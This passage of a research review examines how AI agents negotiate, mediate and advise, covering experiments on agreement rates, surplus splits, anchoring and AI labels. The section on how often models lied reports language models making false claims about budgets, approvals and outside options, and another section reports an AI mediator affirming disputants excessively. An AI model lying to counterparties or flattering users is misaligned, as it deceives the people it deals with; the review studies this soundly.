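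A high agreement rate can therefore hide bad deals. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), AI agents bargaining with each other reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of negotiations, yet the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 330 Chinese civil disputes and measured separately whether every party accepted the mediator's solution, how satisfied each was, and how likely the dispute still was to end in court. It found a pattern of surface-level consensus, in which people go along with a solution without being reconciled to it. Language models played the disputants and graded the results, so the study is more useful as a reason to measure these outcomes separately than as evidence of how people behave.

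### A dispute over a basketball jersey

Most early research on language models as mediators evaluated the quality of their messages. Hale and earlier collaborators had a model read finished disputes and write the messages it would have sent, and outside raters preferred these to messages by human novices. Because the disputes were already over, this did not show whether the model's messages would have affected them.

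In September 2026, Hale and Gratch reported an experiment with live disputes. In the scenario, a buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived. The seller says the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They can negotiate the refund (none, partial or full), the removal of each review, and apologies.

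The sellers were 164 people recruited online. OpenAI's GPT-4o always played the buyer, because the researchers wanted an opponent that would reliably act angry enough to make a mediator necessary. Some disputes had no mediator, some had another online recruit with no special training, and some had a pair of OpenAI models. The smaller model, GPT-5 mini, read each new message and rated the need to intervene from one to ten, and GPT-5 wrote a message whenever the rating exceeded seven. Human and AI mediators had nearly identical instructions, and both could see how much each side said it cared about each issue.

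| Mediator | Disputes | Ended in impasse |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human novice | 50 | 58.0% |

The AI-mediated disputes failed least often, but differences at least this large would appear about half the time if mediation had no effect (*p* = .53). With groups of this size, two conditions would have to differ by nearly 20 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence of an improvement, though it could have missed a useful one. The human mediators earned a bonus of $1.50 to $3.00 only if the parties agreed, so they had a reason to press for settlement, but this did not visibly raise the agreement rate.

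To measure the value of a deal, Hale and Gratch had each seller divide 100 points among the issues. They fixed the buyer's points at 57 for a refund, 16 for removal of the seller's review, 14 for keeping the buyer's own review and 13 for an apology. Each side earns its points for an issue in proportion to how fully it gets its way, so a partial refund earns each side half of its refund points. A side's score is its total across all issues, and joint points are the sum of the two scores.

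Room for trade exists when the two sides care about different things. Hale and Gratch measure it as integrative potential,

IP = 1 − (**b** · **s**) / (|**b**| |**s**|),

where **b** and **s** are the lists of points that the buyer and seller give to the same issues. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It equals 1 when both sides spread their points in the same proportions, which makes the integrative potential 0. A seller who put all 100 points on refusing the refund would have an integrative potential of only 0.08 with this buyer, since the buyer also cares most about the refund. A seller who cared only about getting the buyer's review removed would have one of 0.77, and a refund in exchange for the review would then suit both sides very well.

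The AI mediator's advantage over the human one grew with integrative potential. For each additional standard deviation of potential, joint points rose by 0.37 of a standard deviation more with the AI, which narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .056). The seller's points rose by 0.39 more (*p* = .04) and the buyer's by 0.27 more (*p* = .16). Both estimates are positive, so nothing suggests that the mediator enriched one party at the other's expense. However, only the seller's gain is statistically significant, and it would not be after correcting for the three tests.

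These regressions left out the disputes with no mediator, so they cannot show that AI mediation is better than no mediation. They also scored every impasse as zero, so the extra joint points could have come from better trades, fewer impasses when there was more to trade, or both.

Joint points have the weakness seen with the fruit basket. The table assumes a seller with the experiment's average preferences (38.9 points for refusing a refund and 30.3 for having the buyer's review removed) and leaves out the other issues.

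| Terms | Seller | Buyer | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund, and the buyer's review stays | 38.9 | 14 | 52.9 |
| Partial refund, and the buyer removes the review | 49.8 | 28.5 | 78.3 |
| Full refund, and the buyer removes the review | 30.3 | 57 | 87.3 |

A partial refund leaves both sides better off than no refund. A full refund raises their joint points further, but leaves the seller worse off than no refund would. A mediator rewarded for joint points would prefer the full refund.

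The payment rule also makes agreement look better for sellers than it might be outside the laboratory, because sellers who walked away earned nothing. In the scenario, however, a seller who walks away has paid no refund and still has its own review posted, which the average seller valued at about 55 points. Some settlements that count as gains in the experiment would leave such a seller worse off than walking away.

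Mediators could step in after each message from a disputant. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of these opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the human novices. In one message, the AI offered a choice between an apology with 20 per cent store credit and a full refund for the returned jersey, each combined with changes to the reviews. In a typical human message, the mediator told the parties that both would have to make some compromises. Concrete proposals are a plausible reason for the additional joint points, though Hale and Gratch say further work is needed to confirm this.

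The AI mediator also seemed to calm sellers. GPT-4.1 scored the emotion in each seller's messages, and negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI intervened. It did not reliably fall after human mediators' messages, or at the points in unmediated disputes where the smaller model would have intervened. The scores are rough, because on a sample of 50 messages GPT-4.1's ratings correlated fairly well with people's for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). Calmer sellers also did not clearly settle more often.

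The experiment could not reveal exploitation. It did not measure the sellers' biases, so we cannot tell whether a seller who settled after a suggestion had recognised a better deal or deferred to the mediator. The buyer was a program with nothing at stake, so the experiment also does not show how a second person would have fared in a mediated deal.

### Finding out what people want

The researchers gave the jersey mediators each side's priorities. A mediator in an ordinary dispute has to ask for them, usually in private conversations before the parties meet. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) describes a system for these conversations, which busy mediators often skip. One GPT-4o module talks to the disputant, another estimates the disputant's priorities, a third checks each reply before it is sent, and a fourth writes a report for the human mediator.

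An experiment compared the AI system with professional mediators, using 38 students preparing for a quarrel between roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. After eight to ten minutes of conversation, trust in the mediator rose by about two thirds of a point on a five-point scale in both groups, and confidence that everyone could benefit rose by a similar amount. The system also estimated the students' preferences more accurately than the professionals did, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95.

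But the system agreed with people too much. About 37 per cent of its messages contained affirmation, roughly twice the rate of the human mediators. After speaking to it, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important (by 0.20 points on average), whereas those who spoke to a professional rated them as less important (by 0.36). Disputants who become more attached to every demand while preparing have less to trade. In a second study, instructing the system to challenge vague answers and ask how the roommate might see things cut the affirmation rate to 17 per cent.

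These conversations make it more plausible that an AI mediator could learn enough to suggest good trades, but no negotiation followed them, so we can't tell whether either side would have gained or lost.

### Advice in a chip-trading game

An AI adviser relies on its principal to follow its suggestions. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how much is lost when people can change or ignore them. They had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player holds chips of several colours and knows only their own value for each colour. On each turn, one player proposes a swap, such as seven red chips for three green. The other two privately accept or refuse, and if both accept, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade. The game ends after nine turns. A player's surplus is the increase in the value of their chips, and the researchers divide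 the group's total surplus by the largest total that trading could have produced.

Every group played three games, each with the same Gemini 2.5 Flash model in a different role. As an adviser, the model recommended a move, which the player could edit or ignore. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had already drafted. As a delegate, it made the move for the player, who could not veto it. Players chose on each turn whether to use the help, and they could not see whether others were using it.

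| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals made with AI help | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Proposals that led to a trade | 44% | 51% | 48% |
| Joint surplus per trade | 2.94 | 2.82 | 3.20 |
| Change in group surplus from the no-AI baseline | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
| Players who would choose it again | 44% | 15% | 19% |

In an earlier experiment that served as the baseline, 72 groups without AI captured 0.537 of the available surplus. Groups with a delegate available captured 0.084 more, a gain of about 16 per cent, but the evidence that the delegate caused it is weak. The *p*-value was .033 before correcting for the three comparisons and .10 afterwards. The average player's surplus rose by 0.028, with a corrected *p*-value of .20. Zhu and colleagues also warn that the participant pool may have changed since the baseline groups played. Neither the adviser nor the coach produced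 a detectable improvement.

Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter". Players who asked the adviser for a proposal changed it 29 per cent of the time, and they made the trade smaller more often than larger. After the coach commented, only 31 per cent of players revised their own proposal, and players deciding whether to accept someone else's offer stuck with their first choice 96 per cent of the time. In adviser games, trades that began with an AI-assisted proposal created 3.20 in joint surplus, compared with 2.68 for trades that players devised alone.

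The filter can explain at most part of the difference, because AI-assisted trades were nearly as valuable in adviser games (3.20) as in delegate games (3.29) and almost as numerous. Most of the difference came from proposals that people wrote without help, which were worth 3.11 in delegate games and 2.68 in adviser games. The delegates may have improved other players' proposals by showing them bolder trades, but the adviser's good proposals should then have had a similar effect. Another possible explanation is time pressure. The model took more than 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to read and edit its advice, whereas the delegate acted without their review.

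In delegate games, players who wrote all their own proposals earned an average of 0.218 of the available surplus, compared with 0.179 in the baseline and 0.201 for players who used the delegate. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as an example of AI agents helping unassisted counterparties rather than exploiting them. The result is at least hard to reconcile with delegates systematically taking surplus from everyone else. But the gain over the baseline was not significant after correction, and the unassisted players had chosen not to use the delegate, so they may have been better at the game to begin with.

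Average surplus could also conceal exploitation of particular players. Human groups tend to leave value unclaimed because they like to swap chips one for one. Some may want equality for its own sake, but others may assume that a chip is worth about the same to everyone. An agent could exploit that assumption by offering one-for-one swaps that were worth far more to its principal. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that joint surplus cannot rule out lopsided trades and call for measures of how the gains from each trade were divided.

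### Support for one side or for both

Advisers can help the person they advise. In an experiment described by Harvard's Program on Negotiation, feedback from ACE, a program that points out a user's mistakes, improved people's negotiating performance more than an alternative kind of feedback did. Bergen and Kraus cite a 2019 study of a coach that suggested tactics to sellers during a negotiation and raised their profits by nearly 60 per cent. If the parties are negotiating only over price, though, a seller's extra profit on a completed sale comes entirely from the buyer.

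*When AI Joins the Table* reports an experiment in which one side, both sides or neither could consult a language model. The participants were 120 senior executives taking negotiation courses between May and November 2024. They played two law firms negotiating over a collection of specialised law books, with several issues that the parties could combine. After two and a half hours of training in using language models to negotiate, they had an hour to prepare, 35 minutes to bargain and a three-minute break. Those with access to a model could use it during the preparation and the break.

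Buyers did 48.2 per cent better than their counterparties when only the buyer had AI support, and sellers did 40.6 per cent better when only the seller had it. When both had it, joint gains were 84.4 per cent higher than in negotiations without AI, and the two sides' gains differed by only 2.2 per cent.

Both sides very probably gained when both had support. For every 100 units of value the unassisted pairs created, the assisted pairs created about 184, or roughly 92 for each side. A party could have lost only if it had been taking more than 91 of the original 100. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because each condition had only 15 negotiations and a few unusually inventive or poor deals could change the percentage a lot.

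The results for one-sided support are harder to interpret, because comparing the two parties' gains in the same deal doesn't show whether the seller lost anything from the buyer's support. A buyer who gains 48.2 per cent more than the seller has about 60 per cent of the total, and the seller has about 40 per cent. If unassisted pairs had split a total of 100 evenly and the total had stayed the same, the seller would have lost about 10 units. If the buyer's better preparation had also made the total at least 24 per cent larger, the seller would have lost nothing.

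The reason for the larger joint gains is also unsettled. Discussing his paper in AI meets Negotiation Expertise's *Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes (Even Without Trust)*, Yadvinder Rana said that pairs exchanged less information when both sides used a language model. He suggested that they needed to tell each other less because they had already explored the possibilities with the model, but called this a theory that needs deeper study. However, the abstract of *When AI Joins the Table* says that these pairs shared 28.7 per cent more information.

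The experiment does not separate exploitation from good preparation. A language model might have taught an executive to open with an extreme price, anticipate objections or offer a package the other firm would like. An unprepared counterparty could do worse against any of these tactics, but only the extreme price is likely to depend on anchoring. Giving both sides support might protect them from each other's tactics, or it might only help them find more to trade.

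### Negotiations with real suppliers

Walmart's supplier chatbot is a delegate rather than a mediator or adviser, but it provides one of the few agreement rates from actual commerce. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, too many for its staff to negotiate with individually. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, explains that about 20 per cent had therefore signed standard terms, often without negotiation. After a pilot, Walmart extended the chatbot to suppliers in the United States, Chile and South Africa. By late 2022, the chatbot had closed deals with 68 per cent of the suppliers it approached.

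That is an impressive number of agreements if the alternative was no negotiation. It doesn't show that the chatbot closes more deals than a human buyer would, because Walmart was not going to pay a human buyer to try. A supplier's agreement is some evidence that it preferred the new terms to the old ones, but it may have agreed because it feared losing a very large customer. To tell which, we would need to know the supplier's costs and other options as well as the terms of the deal.

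According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, companies that do not already supply a buyer often suspect that it uses automated negotiations only to make existing suppliers cut their prices. If they are right, the buyer is deceiving its existing suppliers about the competition rather than exploiting a bias.

Revilla and Saenz report that Maersk's AI obtained better prices after more rounds of negotiation with the same supplier. It might have learned which terms the supplier cared about and offered them in return for a discount, which could benefit both companies. It might equally have learned how long the supplier usually holds out before giving in, and the prices alone don't show which explanation is right.

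In the experiments in *Brave new procurement deals*, business students and professional negotiators played suppliers selling to a chatbot built on ChatGPT. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to compete, it won larger discounts and better payment terms, and finished sooner. When they instructed it to collaborate, suppliers trusted it more, were happier with the outcome and were more willing to deal with it again. A company that tracked only discounts and closing times would choose the competitive chatbot, and would find out what suppliers thought of it only if they stopped doing business with the company.

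## How AI agents split value with people

The competitive chatbot in *Brave new procurement deals* won bigger discounts because researchers had told it to compete. In a classroom exercise, OpenAI's GPT-5 had only the instructions for its role, and it took 58 per cent of the surplus when bargaining with negotiation students. It may have profited from their biases, but a skilled bargainer would also get more than half from people who had none.

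*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes this exercise and several others, all adapted from business-school courses. The students were finishing a semester-long negotiation course at an American university. Each student exchanged typed messages with GPT-5 for up to six rounds, and each side knew only its own payoffs and outside option.

### Selling a property to GPT-5

In one exercise, the student sells a small property and GPT-5 buys it. Price is the only issue, and the joint surplus is always $200,000. Of 89 sessions, 82 (92.1 per cent) ended in a deal.

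Zhu, Cui and colleagues drew 68 of those deals at random, balanced so that the student and GPT-5 spoke first equally often. GPT-5 worked alone in half of them. In the other half, it had planning software that made it summarise what the student seemed to want and write a private plan before each message. The software's instructions recommend anchoring in the early rounds.

| | GPT-5's average surplus | Student's average surplus | GPT-5's share |
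|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | $116,279 | $83,721 | 58.1% |
| GPT-5 with planning software | $124,824 | $75,176 | 62.4% |
| All 68 deals | $120,551 | $79,449 | 60.3% |

GPT-5's lead over the students was statistically significant with and without the software, but the difference between the two versions was not (*p* = .21), so there is no good evidence that the advice to anchor helped. GPT-5 may have opened ambitiously without the advice, and the software also changed other aspects of its behaviour. These shares exclude failed negotiations. If these count as zero, GPT-5 averaged about 56 per cent of the available surplus and the students about 37 per cent.

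The students were always the sellers, and no two students played this exercise against each other. A student buyer might therefore have done just as well as GPT-5. Negotiations between AI models show how much a role can matter. In a similar exercise, a homeowner and a contractor haggle over the price of a job. To rank 13 models, Zhu, Cui and colleagues fitted an equation for μ, the share that the model in one of the two roles can expect:

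log(μ / (1 − μ)) = (θ₁ − θ₂) + γ*x* + φ.

The skills of the two models are θ₁ and θ₂, and φ is the advantage of the role itself. The term γ*x* accounts for which model speaks first, with *x* equal to 1 or −1. For models without planning software, φ was 0.48 in the homeowner exercise. If two models are equally skilled and speaking order makes no difference, a φ of 0.48 gives the favoured role about 62 per cent of the surplus. A split like the one in the property sale can therefore arise between equally skilled models.

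Speaking first was a slight disadvantage in the homeowner exercise, of about four percentage points. This is consistent with Petrowsky and colleagues' finding that making the first offer is an advantage, because an opening message need not contain a price.

Other evidence suggests that GPT-5 is generally good at haggling. In the homeowner exercise, where it played both roles equally often, it took 63 per cent of the surplus against the 12 other models. Its success in the property sale can therefore be explained without anything specific to human opponents, such as deference to a machine. Anchoring could still have contributed in both exercises if models are also prone to it.

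### Negotiating a job offer

The students did better when they negotiated more than price. In another exercise, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate seven issues, including salary, bonus, start date and location. Their interests conflict on some issues and coincide on others. The students did this exercise as a take-home assignment, right after coaching on how to trade across issues. GPT-5 always had the planning software.

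Of 55 sessions, 51 (92.7 per cent) ended in a deal. Zhu, Cui and colleagues again drew a balanced set, this time of 40 deals in which students were recruiters and candidates equally often. The students took 53.8 per cent of the surplus on average and GPT-5 took 46.2 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = .27). The experiment was probably large enough to detect a medium-sized difference, but it could have missed a small one.

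The students' average share was near one half, but some students must have done very well against GPT-5 and others very badly. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from 44.5 to 62.9 per cent, which implies that individual shares had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. If the students who did badly shared a bias, we could not tell from the average.

The experiment also had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped. *PieArena* cites a 2011 study by Uta Herbst and Sabine Schwarz in which students with some training outperformed untrained students, and professional negotiators did not significantly outperform the trained students. People without training may therefore do worse against GPT-5 than the students in this experiment, who did not get an equal split in the property sale even after a semester of instruction.

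GPT-5's advantage was smaller in the job negotiation than in the property sale. This is what we would expect if the advantage came mainly from anchoring, because Petrowsky and colleagues found that first offers matter less as the number of issues grows. If GPT-5 were better at bargaining in general, that should have helped it in both exercises.

With planning software, GPT-5 ranked first of the 13 models at the job negotiation when they played each other. It is also good at finding joint gains. In a similar job exercise, 23 pairs of students reached 87 per cent of the largest possible joint surplus on average, while pairs of GPT-5 copies without planning software reached 96 per cent.

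However, the two exercises differed in more than the number of issues. The students had extra coaching before the job negotiation, worked at home instead of in class, and did not always play the same role. The coaching alone could account for the better result, so the contrast is consistent with anchoring but does not test for it. The price result should worry people more in practice, because many everyday negotiations, such as those over an internet bill, involve little besides price.

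### How often the models lied

An agent can also increase its share by lying. Zhu, Cui and colleagues used GPT-5 to count lies in the negotiations between models. GPT-5 read each transcript and both sides' private instructions, then listed every false statement of fact, such as false claims about a boss's approval, the agent's own budget or outside option, or the existence of a rule. Vague remarks like "budget is tight" did not count.

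The table gives the number of lies per 100 messages for five models without planning software.

| Model | All exercises | Price only | Several issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 24 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34 | 35 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 50 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 29 | 20 |
| Grok 4 | 11 | 21 | 7 |

Many models lied more when they negotiated only the price, though Gemini 3 Pro was a clear exception. OpenAI's o4-mini changed the most, from 6 lies per 100 messages when negotiating several issues to 47 when negotiating price alone. Zhu, Cui and colleagues suggest that haggling over a price depends more on claims the other side can't check, such as costs or outside quotes. The count of lies also includes bluffs about one's own limits, which the American Bar Association's rules generally permit lawyers to make.

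Two people independently scored 96 of the transcripts. GPT-5's counts matched their average fairly well (a correlation of 0.755), and the two people's counts had a correlation of 0.64 with each other. Zhu, Cui and colleagues also tried seven other models as judges. The eight judges agreed only weakly, scoring 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Large differences between models are therefore more credible than small ones.

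In deals over several issues, models that lied more than their opponents took a slightly larger share of the surplus. A gap of one lie per message, which would be unusually large, was associated with about 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus. A more typical gap, of one standard deviation, was associated with 1.9 points more. This is only a correlation, and hard bargainers may also lie more.

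Nobody counted the lies that GPT-5 told students. In the homeowner exercise, it lied less than half as often with planning software (13 lies per 100 messages) as it did alone (29), but its share in the property sale was, if anything, larger with the software. Lying is therefore unlikely to be the main source of its advantage over the students, although the opponents and exercises were different. A lie about an outside quote would also work on a seller without any bias.

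A hard bargainer can also make a good impression. GPT-5.2 rated how suitable each model seemed for repeat business, on criteria such as honesty and fair dealing. GPT-5 took the largest average share of any model, yet it scored 64 out of 100, almost level with the top score. Its score may be slightly too high, since GPT models rated their own family about one point higher than other judges did. *PieArena* did not report whether the students would have wanted to deal with GPT-5 again.

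### Dividing 100 points with GPT-5.4

Neither of the exercises with students compared AI opponents with human ones. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) made that comparison in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, using a laboratory experiment at the University of Osaka in March 2026. The 78 participants played ten rounds of a game in which two players divide 100 points. One group of 26 played against each other, and another 26 played against GPT-5.4. The remaining 26 also played against GPT-5.4, but a participant's payment could depend on what GPT-5.4 had earned against somebody else.

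The players take turns making offers, for at most three stages. If they agree in the second stage, the first mover's points count for 0.6 of their value and the second mover's for 0.4. If they agree in the third, the same factors apply again. If they haven't agreed by the end of the third stage, both get nothing.

Players who care only about money, and know that the other does too, can work out what to offer by starting from the end:

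1. In the third stage, the first mover can keep practically all 100 points, because a refusal leaves both with nothing. After two delays those points are worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36.
2. In the second stage, the second mover must therefore offer 60 points, which are worth 0.6 × 60 = 36 to the first mover. The second mover keeps 40, worth 0.4 × 40 = 16.
3. In the first stage, the first mover has to offer only 16 and can keep 84.

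Almost nobody offered so little. GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 in 253 of its 260 rounds as first mover. If the offer was accepted, it kept 60 per cent of the points, nearly the same share that GPT-5 took in the property sale.

In this game, a person who turns down 40 points cannot earn more by making a counteroffer, because even all 100 points would be worth only 40 to them in the second stage. Someone who wanted money and reasoned perfectly would therefore accept. The split comes from the first mover's stronger position, not from a mistake by the other side. It is also far more generous to the second mover than the 84 to 16 split that theory predicts.

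| | Against a person | Against GPT-5.4 | Against GPT-5.4 when its earnings could go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| People's acceptance of opening offers below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Average points for people who moved first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Average points for people who moved second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
| Agreement rate | 91.5% | 98.1% | 100% |

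People offered GPT-5.4 less than they offered each other. As first movers, they earned more against it than they did against other people, and as second movers they earned slightly less. Averaged over both roles, they earned more against GPT-5.4 (about 46.5 points) than against another person (44.7).

More of the negotiations with GPT-5.4 ended in agreement, and its counteroffers are one likely reason. When it turned down an opening offer, it proposed giving the person 58 points on average, close to the 60 that the theory recommends. People who rejected another person's offer proposed giving that person only 27. Impasses were too rare for Fu and colleagues to analyse separately, so this explanation is tentative.

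Fu and colleagues interpret the lower offers to GPT-5.4 as a sign that people feel less obliged to be fair to a machine. Participants also reported less anger and disappointment after bargaining with it. When GPT-5.4's earnings might go to a person, participants did not make more generous offers, but they were more willing to accept low ones. Refusing an offer could then cost another participant money.

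The size of this last effect is uncertain. The main test treats about 130 decisions in each group as independent, although the same 26 people each made several of them. Participants also had to infer that GPT-5.4's earnings might go to somebody else, because the instructions explained only how their own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings.

Experience made people more accepting, and in the last five rounds they were significantly more willing to accept a low offer from GPT-5.4 than from a person. This helped GPT-5.4, but people were learning to take the choice that earned them more, so it is not evidence that the model exploited them.

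### When only the label says AI

GPT-5.4 differs from a human opponent both in being an AI and in how it plays. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) separated these differences by using only human players and changing only how the screen described them. The 2,234 participants played ten rounds in groups of three. In each round, at least two players had to agree on how to divide 12 points, and they could leave the third with nothing. Players saw each opponent labelled "Human" or "AI" but did not know their own label.

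In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.73 a round on average and those labelled Human earned £0.88, a difference of about 18 per cent. The gap showed little sign of changing over the ten rounds.

Some of the gap arose because players labelled AI were part of the final agreement in only 83.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 88.2 per cent for those labelled Human. But about 71 per cent of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements that players labelled AI did join. Even when all three players agreed to a deal, those labelled AI got less. The disadvantage was already present in the opening offers, where players labelled Human who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the one labelled Human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI.

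An agreement rate would therefore not have shown most of the disadvantage or who bore it, which matters when an AI system negotiates for somebody. Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI players acted independently and others that they acted on behalf of a human. The gap was £0.16 a round with the first description and £0.15 with the second. This gave little evidence that mentioning the human helped, though the experiment could not quite rule out a small benefit. In Osaka, too, people did not make better offers when a human might benefit.

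The reason for the lower offers is less clear. Participants may have thought that an AI has no use for money, although this makes less sense if it represents a person. They may instead have expected an AI to accept less. That expectation could be mistaken, but the mistake would benefit the participants at the expense of the AI's principal, which is the reverse of an agent exploiting its counterparty.

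### What an unequal split proves

The recorded split of about 60 to 40 in the property sale does not show how much GPT-5 gained from the students' biases. The students averaged $79,449. If unbiased sellers would have averaged $90,000 against the same GPT-5, the students lost an average of $10,551 through bias. If unbiased sellers would also have averaged $79,449, GPT-5 gained nothing from bias.

Likewise, in the job negotiation, GPT-5 could have exploited some students' biases and still finished with less than half of the surplus if unbiased students would have taken 60 per cent. An unequal split is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for exploitation. The table shows which causes of an unequal split each experiment can rule out.

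| Possible cause | Property sale with GPT-5 | Points game with GPT-5.4 | Game with AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Possible, since students always sold | A main cause, since moving first is an advantage; it evens out only in averages over both roles | Ruled out, since all players had the same role |
| Skill | Possible | Possible | Ruled out, since people made every decision |
| Information | Neither side knew the other's limit, but GPT-5 may know more about bargaining | Ruled out, since both sides knew the rules | Ruled out |
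| Patience | Possible | The rules set the cost of delay | Ruled out |
| Attitude to AI | Possible | Measured by comparison with human pairs | The only thing that varied |
| Bias | Possible | Possible, but not needed to explain why people accept 40 points | Possible, but not to the advantage of the player labelled AI |

In the property sale, even a student with no bias might have been less patient than GPT-5 and conceded a little to avoid an impasse. The incentives in *PieArena* included a $200 lottery prize for completed deals, so a student who held out for a better price risked losing a chance at the prize, while GPT-5 had nothing comparable to lose. However, the students also received individual feedback and had course credit at stake, which gave them some reason to care about more than closing a deal.

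The students knew they were negotiating with an AI. If they felt about it as participants in the other two experiments did, this would have reduced GPT-5's share, and its 60 per cent would understate how well it bargained. But attitudes to AI can also help an agent. Fu and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and Jin (2024) in which people adjusted their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. An agent that profits from that belief may be exploiting a bias if its offers are no better informed than a person's. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) say in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* that the evidence is mixed on whether people respond to AI negotiators as they do to human ones.

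The rules of the negotiation can also change the split. Fu and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which people acting as retailers bargained with language models acting as suppliers. The results mostly resembled those of negotiations between people. The models obtained higher wholesale prices only when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides were limited to exchanging structured offers. Because this advantage depended on the rules, it is hard to attribute to a general human weakness.

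*Brave new procurement deals* comes closer to showing that an agent's conduct matters. Suppliers faced a chatbot in every condition, so a general attitude to AI cannot explain why the competitive version won better terms. The instructions changed how the chatbot bargained, which changed the deal. Suppliers who faced the competitive version also used more insistent and intimidating language. But firmness also works on unbiased suppliers, and the experiments did not include a group known to lack a particular bias.

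So none of these studies shows that a language model exploited a person's bias. The scripted agents that told the fixed-pie lie come closer, because their designers chose a tactic that depends on a specific false belief. To separate bias from the other causes, a study would need to compare counterparties who differ only in that bias.

The tested models are also no longer the strongest available. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and OpenAI has released more capable models since the Osaka experiment with GPT-5.4. But newer models do not necessarily take more. When the models in *PieArena* haggled with each other over a price, GPT-5.2, released four months after GPT-5, took 51 per cent of the surplus, compared with GPT-5's 63 per cent.

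## How AI agents split value with other AI agents

The models in *PieArena* negotiated with each other on behalf of imaginary homeowners and contractors. When real people delegate on both sides and an agent concedes too much, the person it represents bears the loss. Suppose the supplier of paper cups also has an agent, and the retailer's agent anchors it by opening at $8 a case. The supplier may never see that offer but still sells at $8.90 a case instead of $9.50. The definition of exploitation applies here too. The benchmark is the deal that an otherwise identical agent without the bias would have reached for the same supplier.

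This comparison is easier with software than with people because researchers can replace the agent while keeping its principal, the goods and the outside options the same. But a better agent usually differs from the original in more than its biases, so a better price alone does not prove that the counterparty exploited the original agent's biases.

### Anchoring a language model

*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one model can anchor another. The researchers took 161 items from a collection of online bargaining dialogues, each with a target price for the seller and a lower one for the buyer. Two copies of the same model bargained over each item twice, with randomly assigned personalities, for 322 negotiations per condition. In one condition, neither side received any advice about anchoring. In another, the researchers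 told the seller to open above its target price. In a third, they also told the buyer that the seller was doing this.

The table shows the average price as a position between the buyer's target (0%) and the seller's target (100%), converted from the published utility scores.

| Model on both sides | No instruction | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
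| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 | 69% | 97% | 83% |

Telling the seller to open high raised the average price by 26 to 44 per cent of the gap between the two targets. Warning the buyer reversed between a sixth and a half of that increase. Personality had no detectable effect on how much a buyer conceded.

Anchoring may not account for the whole increase. In one example, an apartment seller opened at $2,550 without the instruction and at $2,750 with it, and the final price rose from $2,150 to $2,450. If an anchor pulls the price only part of the way towards itself, raising the opening by $200 cannot raise the price by $300. The two negotiations may have differed by chance, or the instruction may have made the seller firmer throughout. A buyer might also reasonably take a high price as a sign of quality.

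Changing only the buyer gives some evidence on the bias itself. QwQ is a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5 and trained to work through a problem at length before it replies. Against the same Qwen2.5 seller, the high opening raised the price by about 29 points for a Qwen2.5 buyer and 18 for a QwQ buyer. The 11-point difference is a rough estimate of what the seller gained from a weakness that better reasoning removes, because QwQ also bargained better when the seller had no instruction to anchor. When the researchers warned QwQ that the opening price was a tactic, the increase disappeared. A price set as a tactic gives little information about the item, so QwQ's concessions without the warning may have been partly reasonable inference.

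Reasoning did not help every model. OpenAI's o1 conceded as much as GPT-4o to an unannounced anchor, and resisted better only after a warning. Prompting an ordinary model to write out its reasoning may help less than training a model to reason. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Lou and Sun in which such prompting was not enough to remove anchoring.

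Ríos and colleagues also argue that anchoring persists in stronger models. They had copies of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and separately copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, play 100 games in which a seller with a cost of 20 to 40 bargains with a buyer who values the item at 60 to 80. They expressed the seller's opening price and the final price as positions between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. The two positions had a rank correlation of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini.

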